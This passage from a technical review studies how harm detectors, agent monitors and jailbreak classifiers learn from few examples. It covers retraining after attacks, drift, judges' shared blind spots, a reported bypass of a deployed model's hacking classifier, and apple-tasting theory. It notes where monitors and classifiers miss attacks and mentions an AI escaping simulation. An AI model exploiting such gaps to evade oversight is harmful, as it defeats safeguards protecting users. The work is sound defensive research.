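The suggestion that agents should seek out catastrophes has a counterpart in bandit theory. This theory studies learners that repeatedly choose among several options, called arms, and observe only the result of the arm they chose. *Online Learning 2*, an Alignment Forum post that develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's, applies bandit theory to the problem Paul Christiano described in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016). The learner first explores where its catastrophes do no damage, either in simulation or with only human overseers seeing the results. It then commits to one arm for real use.

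Suppose an arm causes a catastrophe on one input in a million. By the rule of three, the learner would need about 3 million ordinary inputs for a 95% chance of finding this out. It can instead draw inputs from a guess about where the arm's catastrophes lie. The guess only has to contain a grain of truth, meaning that for some known number a and every input x,

guessed probability of x ≥ (true probability of x, given a catastrophe) / a.

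If a is 100, at least one in 100 inputs drawn from the guess causes a catastrophe, so about 300 trials are enough to show that the arm can cause one. In general, about 3a trials are enough, however rare catastrophes are in ordinary use.

The post proves a more general result for arms that also earn rewards. Let b be the highest reward and 1/τ the cost of a catastrophe, where τ is a very small number. To find an arm within ε of the best of K arms, with probability 1 − δ, a standard method needs a number of ordinary inputs proportional to

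K × (b + 1/τ)² × ln(1/δ) / ε².

The post's method samples from the guess, corrects for this with importance weights like those used for language models, and caps the penalty for any one catastrophe at a(b + ε). This cap replaces 1/τ in the formula. With a = 100, b = 1, ε = 0.1 and τ = one in a million, the replacement makes the bound about 80 million times smaller.

Capping the penalty does not make a dangerous arm worth pulling. An arm with an expected catastrophe cost above b + ε still receives an average penalty of at least b + ε, which its rewards cannot offset. For an arm with a lower expected cost, the grain of truth keeps every weighted penalty below the cap, so the cap has no effect. In the comments, the post's side concedes that the squared dependence on a is "almost certainly unnecessary", which is consistent with the simpler calculation of 3a trials.

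Under this result, the main difficulty is guessing well how catastrophes are distributed, rather than finding rare events. If the learner guesses that catastrophes are spread like ordinary inputs, a is a million in this example, and rarity makes learning as hard as it was before. If the guess gives no probability to some real cause of catastrophe, no value of a is large enough. A guess based on the usual deaths in Road Runner could easily have left out the top right-hand corner.

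The grain-of-truth assumption must also hold for every arm, the learner must know how often each input occurs in real use, and at least one arm must carry no risk. Exploration must also be harmless, which would no longer be true if an AI system could escape from its simulation. The post calls these requirements "very tricky to meet".

A sequel, *Online Learning 3*, lets an adversary choose the inputs instead of assuming a fixed distribution. It also has no separate exploration phase, so the learner decides at each step whether to act or to run a harmless check. Over T steps, the number of checks and the learner's regret both grow no faster than about T^(5/6), regardless of τ. Regret is how much worse the learner does than the best single arm. Ignoring constants, the bound on checks is 100,000 in the first million steps, or one step in ten. It falls to one step in 100 only after a trillion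 steps.

The learner still needs an arm without risk, and risk estimates that are never too low and, overall, not much too high. Many AI systems can avoid catastrophe by doing nothing, but according to the post, a self-driving car can't always do so. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies a learner that always has a safe choice because it can abstain and receive zero reward.

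### Later human-trained blockers

Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a similar blocker on a simulated puck that had to stay out of a forbidden area. The blocker worked when the puck could stop at once, but failed when stopping from full speed took about a dozen steps. Their own method simulates the next few steps with a learned model of the environment and intervenes if any of them looks catastrophic. It allowed almost no catastrophes in either version of the task.

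Xu and colleagues needed about three to five hours of human labelling per task. They reduced this time by sometimes starting the agent near an obstacle and by withholding the penalty so that the agent kept making mistakes. Both lower ρ in the cost formula.

A blocker can also score well on held-out examples and still prevent few catastrophes. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) trained blockers for an agent crossing a small island surrounded by water. A blocker trained on 1,000 labelled steps from a standard agent caught 96% of the catastrophic actions in a held-out test. But a standard agent with a blocker trained on that many steps still entered the water 157 times during training, compared with 188 times without a blocker.

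The agent may have moved into situations that the labelled steps didn't cover. It could also try again after each blocked action, so even a detector that missed few attempts could let many catastrophes through. Prakash and colleagues got better results by also changing the agent. When the agent first planned its moves with a learned model of the island, it entered the water 100 times without a blocker and 22 times with one.

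Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, guaranteed a limit on their detector's average miss rate using very few failures. The detector compares a drone's current state with recorded failures and safe states, and raises an alarm if the current state is similar enough to a failure. If future failures come from the same distribution as the N recorded ones, the next is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all N + 1. A threshold that catches all N recorded failures therefore misses the next one with probability at most 1/(N + 1). With 25 simulated crashes, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 3.8%.

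The 3.8% is well below the zero-failure bound's ceiling of about 11% after 25 catches in 25 trials, but it is an average over many possible sets of 25 crashes, and the detector built from any one set may do worse. Guaranteeing an average miss rate of at most 1% takes 99 failures, compared with 299 under the zero-failure bound. If builders set the threshold at the least suspicious of 99 held-out failures, there is still a 37% chance that the detector's true miss rate is above 1%.

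The guarantee also weakens when new failures differ from the recorded ones. In one simulation, Feldman and colleagues collected crashes from only one side of a room, and the detector missed many more crashes when the drone flew on the other side. When a quarter of the recorded crashes came from that other side, the miss rate stayed close to the 5% target.

Using the detector to steer the drone can cause a similar change. The original drone crashed in 52% of runs. When its planner treated the suspected danger zone as an obstacle, it still crashed in 32% of runs, at places the detector had not marked. Crashes fell to 14% when the drone flew as before until the detector raised an alarm, then steered towards a recorded safe route.

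Builders of monitors for language-model agents can now get most of their labels without a person watching. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that judges each proposed action and either allows it, asks for clarification or stops it. A language model went through recorded tasks and marked the first visible sign of risk, the step that broke a rule and the last step at which stopping would still prevent the harm. Other models then wrote new examples of failures that were rare in the data or that the monitor handled badly, and paired each with a nearly identical harmless case.

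This greatly reduces the human time in the cost formula, but the monitor now depends on how well the invented failures match real ones. On five benchmarks, the monitor scored 53 on Youden's J, which is 100 minus the miss rate and the false alarm rate in percentage points, so its two error rates add up to 47 points. The best competing open-source monitor scored 46.2.

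## Chatbot misuse: detectors updated after one observed attack

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways to get an answer anyway, called *jailbreaks*. Many developers use a separate classifier to block these attacks. Research on these classifiers provides the strongest evidence that a harm detector can learn from very few examples. The Pong classifier needed about 120 blocked catastrophes, while one jailbreak classifier learned a great deal from a single example of each family of attacks. A family is a group of attacks that use the same approach, treated here as one kind of harm.

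### One example from each of six families

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assume that some attacks will always succeed, so they propose that developers watch for successful attacks and quickly retrain a classifier to block similar ones. They tested this on six published families of attacks and three chatbots, each guarded by a classifier that reads the user's message first. They gave the defence one successful attack from each family. A language model summarised the approach behind each example and wrote 1,000 variants that used it to make other harmful requests. The researchers then trained the classifier on these variants and a similar number of harmless queries.

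On new attacks from the same six families, the average success rate fell more than 240-fold. Peng and colleagues also prepared an altered version of each family to imitate attackers who change a method once developers start blocking it. The success rate of these altered attacks fell more than 15-fold.

Another defence used text-matching patterns that a language model wrote from the same examples and variants. It cut the attacks' success rate more than 15-fold on the original families, but lost much more of its effect on the altered versions than the retrained classifier did. The classifier seems to have learned something more general than the wording of the examples.

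To keep the classifier from blocking almost everything, Peng and colleagues set its threshold so that the refusal rate on the training data stayed the same. Refusals of harmless queries from real chats then rose only slightly. This test was fairly easy because the harmless training queries came from the same collection, and filters had already removed inappropriate messages from it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier probably did well partly because it had adapted to that collection. Harmless queries that resemble attacks would be a harder test.

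The number of variants mattered much more than the quality of the model that wrote them. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the single examples alone, 12% of attacks still succeeded, averaged over the original and altered families. With 1,000 variants per family, about 1.3% did. The researchers repeated examples to keep the training set the same size in both cases, so the improvement came from variety rather than longer training. Replacing the weakest generating model (8 billion parameters) with the strongest (405 billion) reduced the success rate by only about 40%, and the rate didn't fall steadily as the models got stronger.

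### What the single example adds

The worst-case training bound can require thousands of harms because few of them reveal the errors in a rule that is almost right. A pretrained classifier usually has an easier choice, because it already has some concept of a harmful request and the many ways people phrase one. Suppose it can distinguish 1,000 styles of message, and a given attack fits only one. A single example then rules out the other 999. The variants keep the style but change the harmful request, which helps the classifier learn that the style matters, not just the subject.

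Counting only the one example leaves out what the classifier and the generating model had already learned. Some of the six families had been public since 2023, so the generating model's training data may have included descriptions of them. An attack that is new to the models as well as to the developer could take more examples to detect.

One example was enough for training, but showing that it was enough took about 100 new attacks from each family on each chatbot. The researchers could generate these attacks themselves, so the test didn't require any real harm.

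Six families are a small sample for predicting how well the method would work on a seventh. Even if it worked on all six, it could still fail on up to 39% of families, based on the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence. That bound assumes the six are a random sample of the families attackers will use, but the researchers chose them from published work. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who learn how the defence works may design new attacks to get around it.

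Classifiers can do very badly on a new family of attacks before they are given an example of it. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that a leading classifier caught only 50%, 20% and 12% of attacks from three unfamiliar families. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025) proposes generating attack-like training text before anyone has observed the attack. Like the bandit learner's guess about where catastrophes lie, this can help only if the generated text resembles the attacks that people later attempt.

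### Ten months of changing attacks

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied how quickly a detector goes out of date. They assembled 3,900 attacks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of attacks at first, but 5.5% nine months later, because the attacks gradually changed. This change is called *drift*, and it violates the stationarity assumption.

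Piet and colleagues retrained a detector each week without paying people to label every new message, which would be very expensive. They started with one month of human labels. Each week, they added the detector's decisions on new messages to the training data, treating them as correct, and trained a new detector. This reduced the miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Retraining on human labels for every message did no better.

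The detector can learn from its own labels when attacks change slowly. If an attacker slightly alters a known attack, last week's detector will probably still flag it. Training on the altered version then helps the next detector recognise further changes. But if the detector labels a new attack as harmless, the next detector learns to let it through.

The table gives miss rates at a false alarm rate of 1%. It includes the conditions in which self-labelling worked badly:

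| Human labels at the start and method of retraining | Never retrained | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, retrained weekly | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week, retrained weekly | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| One week, retrained monthly | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| One month, retrained weekly on only the most uncertain half of the data | 2.0% | 2.2% | Not tested |
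| One month, retrained weekly with most of the model frozen | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

In the last four rows, self-labelling did slightly worse than no retraining. These differences may be noise, because Piet and colleagues repeated only the main comparison, and the 2.0% for a detector that is never retrained is uncertain by about two points either way. At a stricter false alarm rate of 0.3%, weekly self-labelling from one week of human labels reduced misses from 4.5% to 2.7%. But in the four rows that have figures for both methods, self-labelling did much worse than human labels in all but the first. A detector that starts with too few human labels makes more labelling mistakes and then trains on them.

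The 3,900 attacks also repeat a lot of material. About 3,000 of them came from only 76 templates, which the researchers combined with different harmful requests. The researchers sampled the templates by popularity on a website where people shared attacks, so a detector that recognises a popular template can catch it hundreds of times. The 0.3% miss rate therefore mainly describes repeated use of known attacks. The researchers also assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector. Attackers who did try could change their attacks faster than self-labelling can follow.

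### Noticing a new family

Piet and colleagues tested the self-labelling detector on two families of automatically generated attacks that were not in the dataset. It caught only 10% of the attacks that produced harmful answers in one family and 14% in the other.

They therefore built a second system, *active monitoring*, which tests what a message can make a chatbot do. When an answer looks harmful, a language model separates the harmful request from the text around it. The system then puts ten other requests into the same text, each for a different type of harm. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, it treats the text as an attack. This caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks from the two new families. On the main dataset, it missed 4.1% of successful attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%, so it was worse than the self-labelling detector on familiar attacks. Piet and colleagues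 suggest using active monitoring to find possible new attacks for human analysts to examine.

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, look for signs of a new attack method across a series of messages. They compare the chatbot's internal representation of each message with stored examples from every known method. Suppose there are n stored examples of one method, and r of them are at least as unusual for that method as the new message. The message then gets the value

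p = (1 + r) / (n + 1).

A small p means the message would be unusual for that method. With 99 stored examples, a message more unusual than all of them has a p of 0.01, and −ln p is about 4.6. Messages that come from the method have an average −ln p of about 1. The detector averages −ln p over the last ten messages, separately for each known method, and keeps the lowest average. It raises an alarm if the lowest average stays above a threshold for three messages in a row. An attacker who switches from one known method to another seldom causes an alarm, because the second method's average soon falls and becomes the lowest.

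The researchers tested this on eleven attack methods, treating each in turn as unknown. The detector flagged the new method in 46% of the series, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole series flagged it in 65%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 series from a single known method. An alarm is therefore good evidence of something new, but the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that nothing new is present.

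Whether the detector noticed a new method depended almost entirely on how much that method differed from the most similar known one, with a correlation of 0.98 across the eleven methods. Missing a close variant of a known attack may matter less because an existing classifier might block it anyway, although the altered families in Peng and colleagues' experiment show that even close variants can be harder to block.

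Qian and colleagues also added their detectors to two existing defences. After an alarm, the system sent every later message in the series for stricter review. On their own, the two defences caught 40% and 30% of attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Adding the detectors raised these figures by 7 to 10 percentage points, assuming that the stricter review would stop every attack it received. About half or more of the attacks still got through.

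The test series also contained only attacks. In the main comparison, 500 messages using a known method came before 500 using the new one. Real attacks arrive among harmless messages from many users, so a developer would first have to pick out the attacks, including the new kind.

### When the judge misses the attack too

Retraining can begin only after someone finds out that an attack has worked. Peng and colleagues assumed that a later review of the chatbot's answers would reveal successful attacks, and they used a language model to judge the answers.

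*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) examined Jev, a commercial judge that estimates the probability that an answer is harmful. In one test, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers. Two other classifiers confidently missed 15 and 16 of the same 30. If their mistakes had been independent of Jev's, each would have missed only three or four. In another set of ten harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed and people had then identified, none of the tested judges built on leading language models caught more than one.

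If a successful attack falls into such a shared blind spot, developers may never see the one example they need to update the detector. A detector that labels its own training data could even add the attack to that data as a harmless message.

Anthropic now has its chatbot Claude assess its own conversations for misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false alarm rate of 1%. Since June 2026, the method has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, which is good evidence that an additional check can help. But the 78% and 94% measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they leave out any harmful conversation that both Claude and the classifier missed.

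### Updates in deployed systems

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that follows much the same procedure as rapid response. The Chinese company Sangfor uses it to update a classifier that protects its customers' chatbots. For each new threat, people confirm the problem and supply at least 30 examples. Language models expand these into about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and other automated steps check the labels and retrain the classifier. The training set includes every example the current classifier labels wrongly or with low confidence, but only some of the easy ones.

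An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Sangfor's staff previously needed 40 to 90 hours. From April to June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without further help. Ming and colleagues report results for six of them using F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both misses and false alarms. The original classifier scored between 22 and 84 on these threats, and the final version between 96 and 99. The test examples came mostly from real traffic and were separate from those used to generate the training data.

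The system failed twice on the fifteenth threat, and staff took over. The language models that generate the training examples produced poor ones because they were weak at writing the kind of text involved. This fits the explanation that a few examples are enough only when pretraining has supplied most of the necessary knowledge.

To find new threats, Sangfor's system looks for messages that differ in meaning from the training data and groups similar ones. It sends a group to human reviewers only when the group has at least 30 members, so that they don't spend time on isolated cases. In practice, the company learns of new harmful topics mainly from customer reports. *AdaptiveGuard* also updates its classifier automatically, but only after it detects unusual messages. When Ming and colleagues tested it, it never reacted to two of the six threats because the messages looked ordinary.

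Human confirmation slows the process, but Ming and colleagues keep it because it makes the training data harder for attackers to corrupt.

Many more harms can occur before a detector is updated than are needed as examples to retrain it. Suppose an attack succeeds 50 times a day, the developer notices it after ten days, and the update takes another four. The attack will have succeeded 700 times by then. Shortening the update to one day would lower the total to 550, while noticing the attack after one day and still taking four to update would lower it to 250. In this example, most of the harm occurs before the developer notices the attack.

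Developers can sometimes get the first example of an attack before it causes any harm. Anthropic pays outsiders to report *universal* jailbreaks, which work for many kinds of harmful request, and hires companies to watch public forums and black markets for signs of new attacks. One bounty programme, which tested an earlier set of Anthropic's classifiers, found one universal jailbreak. A reported attack that nobody has yet misused is a near miss, and it can be as useful for training a classifier as an attack that caused harm.

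In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past the classifiers meant to stop Claude Fable 5 from helping with hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. The US government nevertheless imposed export controls after learning of the researchers' report, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users from 12 June to 1 July. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases.

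This is further evidence that developers can fix a known weakness quickly. Once they know an attack, they can repeat it as often as they like, so a figure such as 99% is easy to check. But the figure applies only to that method and is weak evidence about the next. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Later changes can reduce such false alarms, and Anthropic has since updated Fable 5's biology classifier so that it flags far fewer harmless requests than at launch.

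Peng and colleagues expect rapid response to work best when each successful attack does little harm, or when an attacker needs many answers over a long period to do serious damage. Developers then have time to notice the attack and retrain the classifier. If a single answer can cause a disaster, they think rapid response alone may be inadequate.

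## Learning online when a blocked action reveals nothing

Developers can retrain a misuse classifier on attacks that got through, but they learn much less from the messages it blocks. When the classifier blocks a message, nobody sees how the chatbot would have answered, so a harmless message can look the same in the records as a real attack. A detector that keeps learning while in use has this problem with every action it blocks.

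Computer scientists study this problem as a form of *online learning*. Events arrive one at a time, and the learner has to decide about each before seeing the next. Its performance is measured by its total number of mistakes. The theory often makes no assumption about where the events come from, so its guarantees hold even if an adversary chooses all of them.

### Halving the list of rules

Suppose the builders have N candidate rules, each of which labels every possible action safe or harmful, and one of the rules is always right. The *halving algorithm*, as Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, called it, follows the majority of the rules that have made no mistake so far. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules drop out. The correct rule never does, so the learner makes at most

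log2 N

mistakes. With 1,024 rules that is 10 mistakes, counting allowed harms and wrongful blocks together, however many events there are. With the 2^100 rules that the constructed monitor can build from 100 warning signs, it is 100. The earlier bound for randomly drawn data asked for about 7,230 harms, but it also told the builders when they could stop training. The online learner never knows whether it has made its last mistake.

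Some sets of rules are easier to learn than their size suggests. To find out how many mistakes are unavoidable, imagine an adversary who always declares the learner's prediction wrong. Suppose deleting too many files at once is harmful, and the highest safe number is 0, 1, 2 or 3. The adversary starts with a deletion of two files and chooses the next action according to the label it has just declared:

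| Label of deleting two files | Next action | Label of the next action | Highest safe number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Delete one file | Harmful | 0 |
| Harmful | Delete one file | Safe | 1 |
| Safe | Delete three files | Harmful | 2 |
| Safe | Delete three files | Safe | 3 |

These four paths form a mistake tree of depth two. Each path fits one of the rules, so the adversary can force two mistakes without ruling out every rule. The *Littlestone dimension* is the depth of the deepest such tree. With full feedback, it equals the smallest limit on mistakes that a deterministic learner (one that makes no random choices) can guarantee.

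With N rules, the dimension is at most log2 N, because a tree of depth d needs a different rule for each of its 2^d paths. It can be much lower. If each of 1,024 rules names a different action as the only harmful one, the dimension is 1, because the learner can allow everything until the one harm occurs, and that harm identifies the rule. The dimension is infinite if the limit can be any amount of data instead of a whole number of files, because the adversary can always pick an amount between the largest known to be safe and the smallest known to be harmful.

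### Learning only from allowed actions

The halving algorithm needs the true label after every decision. With *one-sided feedback*, the learner receives the label only after allowing an action. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (2000) call this problem *apple tasting*, because the only way to tell whether an apple is good is to taste it.

In this literature, label 1 means a good apple and predicting 1 means tasting it. For a harm detector, these become a safe action and a decision to allow it:

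| | Safe action (label 1) | Harmful action (label 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Allow (predict 1) | Correct, and the learner sees the label | Allowed harm, and the learner sees the label |
| Block (predict 0) | Wrongful block, and the learner sees nothing | Correct, but the learner sees nothing |

The papers therefore call an allowed harm a "false positive" and a wrongful block a "false negative", the reverse of the usual terms for a detector that flags harm.

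A *permissive* learner allows an action if any surviving rule labels it safe. It never blocks a safe action, because it blocks only when all the surviving rules, including the correct one, label the action harmful. With 1,024 rules, it can allow at most 1,023 harms, because each harm eliminates at least one rule and the correct rule always survives. It can reach that maximum if each rule labels a different action as the only safe one and the adversary offers the actions in turn, because each harm then eliminates just one rule.

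Blocking more often doesn't avoid the problem in this example, because the adversary can offer the same action up to 1,023 times. If the learner blocks it every time, the action turns out to be the safe one, and every block was a mistake. If the learner allows it, the action is harmful, and the adversary moves on to the next one. Within about a million events, any deterministic learner makes at least 1,023 mistakes, compared with at most 10 under full feedback. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) proves the same ceiling of N − 1 for a related problem, in which the learner can predict several labels at once, and shows how to translate apple tasting into that problem.

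A *cautious* learner blocks an action if any surviving rule labels it harmful. It allows no harms, but it also allows only actions that every surviving rule labels safe, so the results never eliminate a rule and it learns nothing. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 actions is harmful and it could be any of them. The cautious learner would block all of them forever, while the permissive learner would allow one harm and then make no further mistakes.

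### Three rates of growth

The halving algorithm can also get stuck under one-sided feedback. If the majority wrongly labels a safe action harmful, the learner blocks it, gets no feedback and makes the same mistake next time. Helmbold and colleagues address this by randomly letting through some actions the learner would otherwise block.

Suppose that with full feedback a learner would allow at most h harms and make at most b wrongful blocks. It now lets each blocked action through with probability q. Discovering each of the b mistakes takes about 1/q wrongful blocks on average, and over T events the random releases cause at most qT extra harms. The expected total is therefore at most

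h + b/q + qT.

This is smallest when q = √(b/T), where it equals h + 2√(bT). For the halving algorithm with 1,024 rules, h and b are each at most 10. Over a million events, the learner would release about one blocked action in 316 and make at most about 6,300 mistakes. The permissive learner makes at most 1,023 mistakes however long it runs, so random releases have the lower limit only for fewer than about 26,000 events.

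Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, prove that, if one rule is always correct, total mistakes can grow in only three ways:

| Set of rules | Total mistakes over T events | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The permissive learner's harms have a fixed limit | Constant | Any finite set of rules |
| Its harms have no fixed limit, but the Littlestone dimension is finite | Proportional to √T | Exactly one of infinitely many actions is safe |
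| The Littlestone dimension is infinite | Proportional to T | A limit that can be any amount of data |

The *effective width* separates these cases. Raman and colleagues end each path of a mistake tree once it contains w safe labels. The effective width W is the smallest w for which the depth of such trees has a limit. When w is 1, a path contains only harms until its first safe label, and the greatest depth is the largest number of harms the permissive learner can incur. A width of 1 therefore gives a constant number of mistakes. Mistakes grow with √T when the width is larger but finite, and with T when it is infinite.

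Safe labels matter because the learner gets no feedback when it wrongly blocks an action. With full feedback, a learner can limit its wrongful blocks to W − 1. Randomly releasing actions it would otherwise block, to discover these mistakes, then adds at most 2√((W − 1)T), by the same calculation as above.

The example with one safe action among infinitely many shows where the square root comes from. Over a million events, a learner can block each action the first 1,000 times and then allow it once. At most 1,000 actions can come up that often, so the learner allows at most 1,000 harms. It also wrongly blocks the safe action at most 1,000 times. A lower threshold would allow more harms, and a higher one would cause more wrongful blocks. Raman and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee fewer than about 125 mistakes here, even if it randomizes its choices.

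That learner is deterministic, but Raman and colleagues had deterministic methods only for special cases. They conjectured that when one rule is always correct, a deterministic learner can succeed wherever a randomised one can. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) confirmed this. The deterministic learner's guarantee is worse by a factor that grows only as the square root of log T, where T is the number of events, so the factor is roughly 4 for a million events.

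If no rule is always right, the learner can only try to do nearly as well as the best one. Raman and colleagues' method gives each rule a weight that falls as its estimated mistakes accumulate. It always keeps at least a small chance of allowing an action, and it divides each observed mistake by the chance of having observed it, as in the importance weighting used for language models. With 1,024 rules and a million events, it makes on average at most about 7,900 more mistakes than the best rule.

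*The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2026) considers a simpler choice between allowing everything and blocking everything. The better option can change over time, and the learner incurs a penalty each time it switches. The learner starts trial periods of allowing at random times and continues each one for as long as allowing has caused less loss than blocking would have since the trial began. Its regret over T events grows as √T, compared with T^(2/3) for standard methods that explore in fixed batches. Ignoring constants, that is a regret of 1,000 rather than 10,000 over a million events.

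### When a harm costs a million times a false alarm

Counting mistakes treats an allowed harm and a wrongful block as equally bad. Suppose instead that a harm costs as much as a million wrongful blocks. If an action is harmful with probability p, allowing it has an expected cost of 1,000,000p and blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Blocking is cheaper when

p > 1 / (1 + 1,000,000),

or about one in a million. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) derives the same type of threshold for deciding when to treat a patient.

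A learner can rarely be this sure about an unfamiliar type of action, because while it blocks that type, it can't collect the roughly 3 million harmless examples it would need.

The cost also changes which learner has the best guarantee. The table gives the worst-case costs for 1,024 rules, with one wrongful block as the unit. The release probability in the third column takes the higher cost of harm into account:

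| Events | Cautious learner | Halving with random releases | Permissive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 16 million | 1.02 billion |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 210 million | 1.02 billion |
| 100 billion | 100 billion | 2 billion | 1.02 billion |

For the first million events, blocking everything doubtful is the safest choice, because even a million wrongful blocks count for no more than one harm. Random releases have the best guarantee over a billion events. Over 100 billion, the permissive learner has the best guarantee, although it may cause 1,023 serious harms. This last result depends on the assumption that enough convenience can offset a harm, which few people would accept if the harm were a death.

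A learner can fall between these extremes by choosing how many rules must agree before it allows an action. Suppose it allows an action only if at most one in 32 of the surviving rules labels it harmful. Each harm then leaves at most one rule in 32, so two harms reduce 1,024 rules to one. With full feedback, each wrongful block eliminates more than one rule in 32, so the learner can make at most 218 of them. The cautious learner would suffer no harms and make at most 1,023 wrongful blocks. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long describe an optimal strategy for trading one kind of mistake against the other in an earlier paper, *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*.

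With one-sided feedback, however, the limits on wrongful blocks disappear unless someone finds out which blocked actions were safe.

### Auditing blocked actions

Releasing blocked actions at random can reveal whether they are harmful, but the expected harm is high. If one harm is as bad as a million wrongful blocks, and only about one blocked interaction in 1,000 is harmful, as with the constructed monitor, each random release does as much expected harm as about 1,000 wrongful blocks. A release is worthwhile only if its result prevents more than that many wrongful blocks later.

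A person can instead examine a random sample of blocked actions, or builders can run the actions where they can do no damage. These audits show whether blocked actions would have been harmful, without allowing any harm. Suppose reviewers check a random one in 100 of the cautious learner's blocks and always judge correctly. With 1,024 rules, the learner then makes at most about 101,000 wrongful blocks on average, however long it runs, and still allows no harms.

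Audits work even better with the monitor's 100 warning signs. The learner starts with all 100 on its list and blocks any interaction that shows one of them. When a reviewer finds that a blocked interaction was safe, the learner removes every sign in that interaction from the list. Each such finding removes at least one sign, so there can be at most 100 findings. If one block in 100 is reviewed, the learner makes at most about 9,900 wrongful blocks on average, even though there are 2^100 possible rules. No harm has to occur, provided that every harmful interaction shows a sign that never appears in a safe one.

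That condition is hard to meet, and so is the assumption that reviewers are always right. If a reviewer once labels a harmful interaction safe, the learner permanently removes the signs that would have caught similar ones. Anthropic's reviewers of training environments made mistakes of this kind. The weighted method for imperfect rules is less fragile, because one wrong label only reduces a rule's weight.

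Reviewers also have to choose what to check. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (2025) studies a learner that can test any case and has to keep its average error below a limit with as few tests as possible. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, it should test the cases whose probability of harm is closest to 50%. If a missed harm is a million times as bad as a wrongful block, and p is the probability of harm, the expected loss from deciding without a test is the smaller of 1,000,000p and 1 − p, which is always less than one wrongful block. A review that is more burdensome than a wrongful block is therefore worthwhile only if the learner can apply the answer to later cases.

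Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues point out that regret grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T if seeing a label always requires a separate action that adds to the loss. Allowing an action reveals its label and can also be the right decision, whereas a separate check always adds loss. Such checks may still be much better when a harm is very severe. A learner can also learn without allowing the harm if it can ask a person before it acts, instead of having its blocks reviewed afterwards.

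### Where the worst case is too harsh

These guarantees cover an adversary who picks the most damaging action at every step. Deliberate attackers may come close to this, but most users of a coding agent aren't trying to, and the difference between this worst case and ordinary use can be enormous.

Take the rule that deleting more than some unknown amount of data is harmful. Against an adversary, mistakes can continue forever. Suppose instead that the amounts are independent draws from one continuous distribution. The permissive learner allows any deletion smaller than the smallest one it knows to be harmful, so it suffers a harm only when a harmful deletion is smaller than all the earlier harmful ones. The k-th harmful deletion has a 1/k chance of this, which gives an expected total of

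1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k.

The detector lets through about 7.5 of the first 1,000 harmful deletions and 14.4 of the first million, and it never blocks a safe one. Random arrival helps because deletions of similar size have similar effects. It would help much less if exactly one action were safe, since each new action could still cause a new harm.

*Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris et al., 2023) studies people who change what they report to get accepted, such as applicants for loans or jobs. If T applicants arrive at random, the learner's regret is at most on the order of √T. If an adversary chooses them, the bound weakens to T^((d+1)/(d+2)), where d is the number of features that describe each applicant. With ten features and a million applicants, the two bounds are roughly 1,000 and 316,000, ignoring constants.

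The learner may also be able to choose the order in which it judges a known list of cases. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies this setting, on the grounds that "no one is forced to buy a particular apple at the market". In the deletion example, the learner can start with the smallest deletion and work upwards. It then allows only one harmful deletion, because that one shows that all larger deletions are harmful too.

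Devale and colleagues find that when the learner chooses the order of the cases and one rule is always correct, the number of mistakes over n cases can be constant, at most logarithmic, roughly √n or linear. Learning then fails only if the VC dimension is infinite. The *VC dimension* is the size of the largest set of cases that the rules can label in every possible way, and for the deletion rule it is only 1. Even when the learner chooses the order, mistakes grow roughly as √n if exactly one of infinitely many actions is safe. A monitor in use can't choose the order because it has to judge whatever the agent proposes, but its builders can choose the order in staged tests, starting with the actions least likely to cause harm.

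The assumption that a blocked action reveals nothing can be too pessimistic. Users often complain when a monitor stops legitimate work, which gives developers some of the missing labels without extra labeling work. But complaints are not a random sample of blocked actions, and an attacker can complain too.

The model assumes that every harm from an allowed action is discovered, which is too optimistic. A chatbot's developer may never learn that an answer helped someone commit a crime. The permissive learner would then treat that answer as safe and could eliminate the correct rule.

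## Irreversible harm: learning by asking for help

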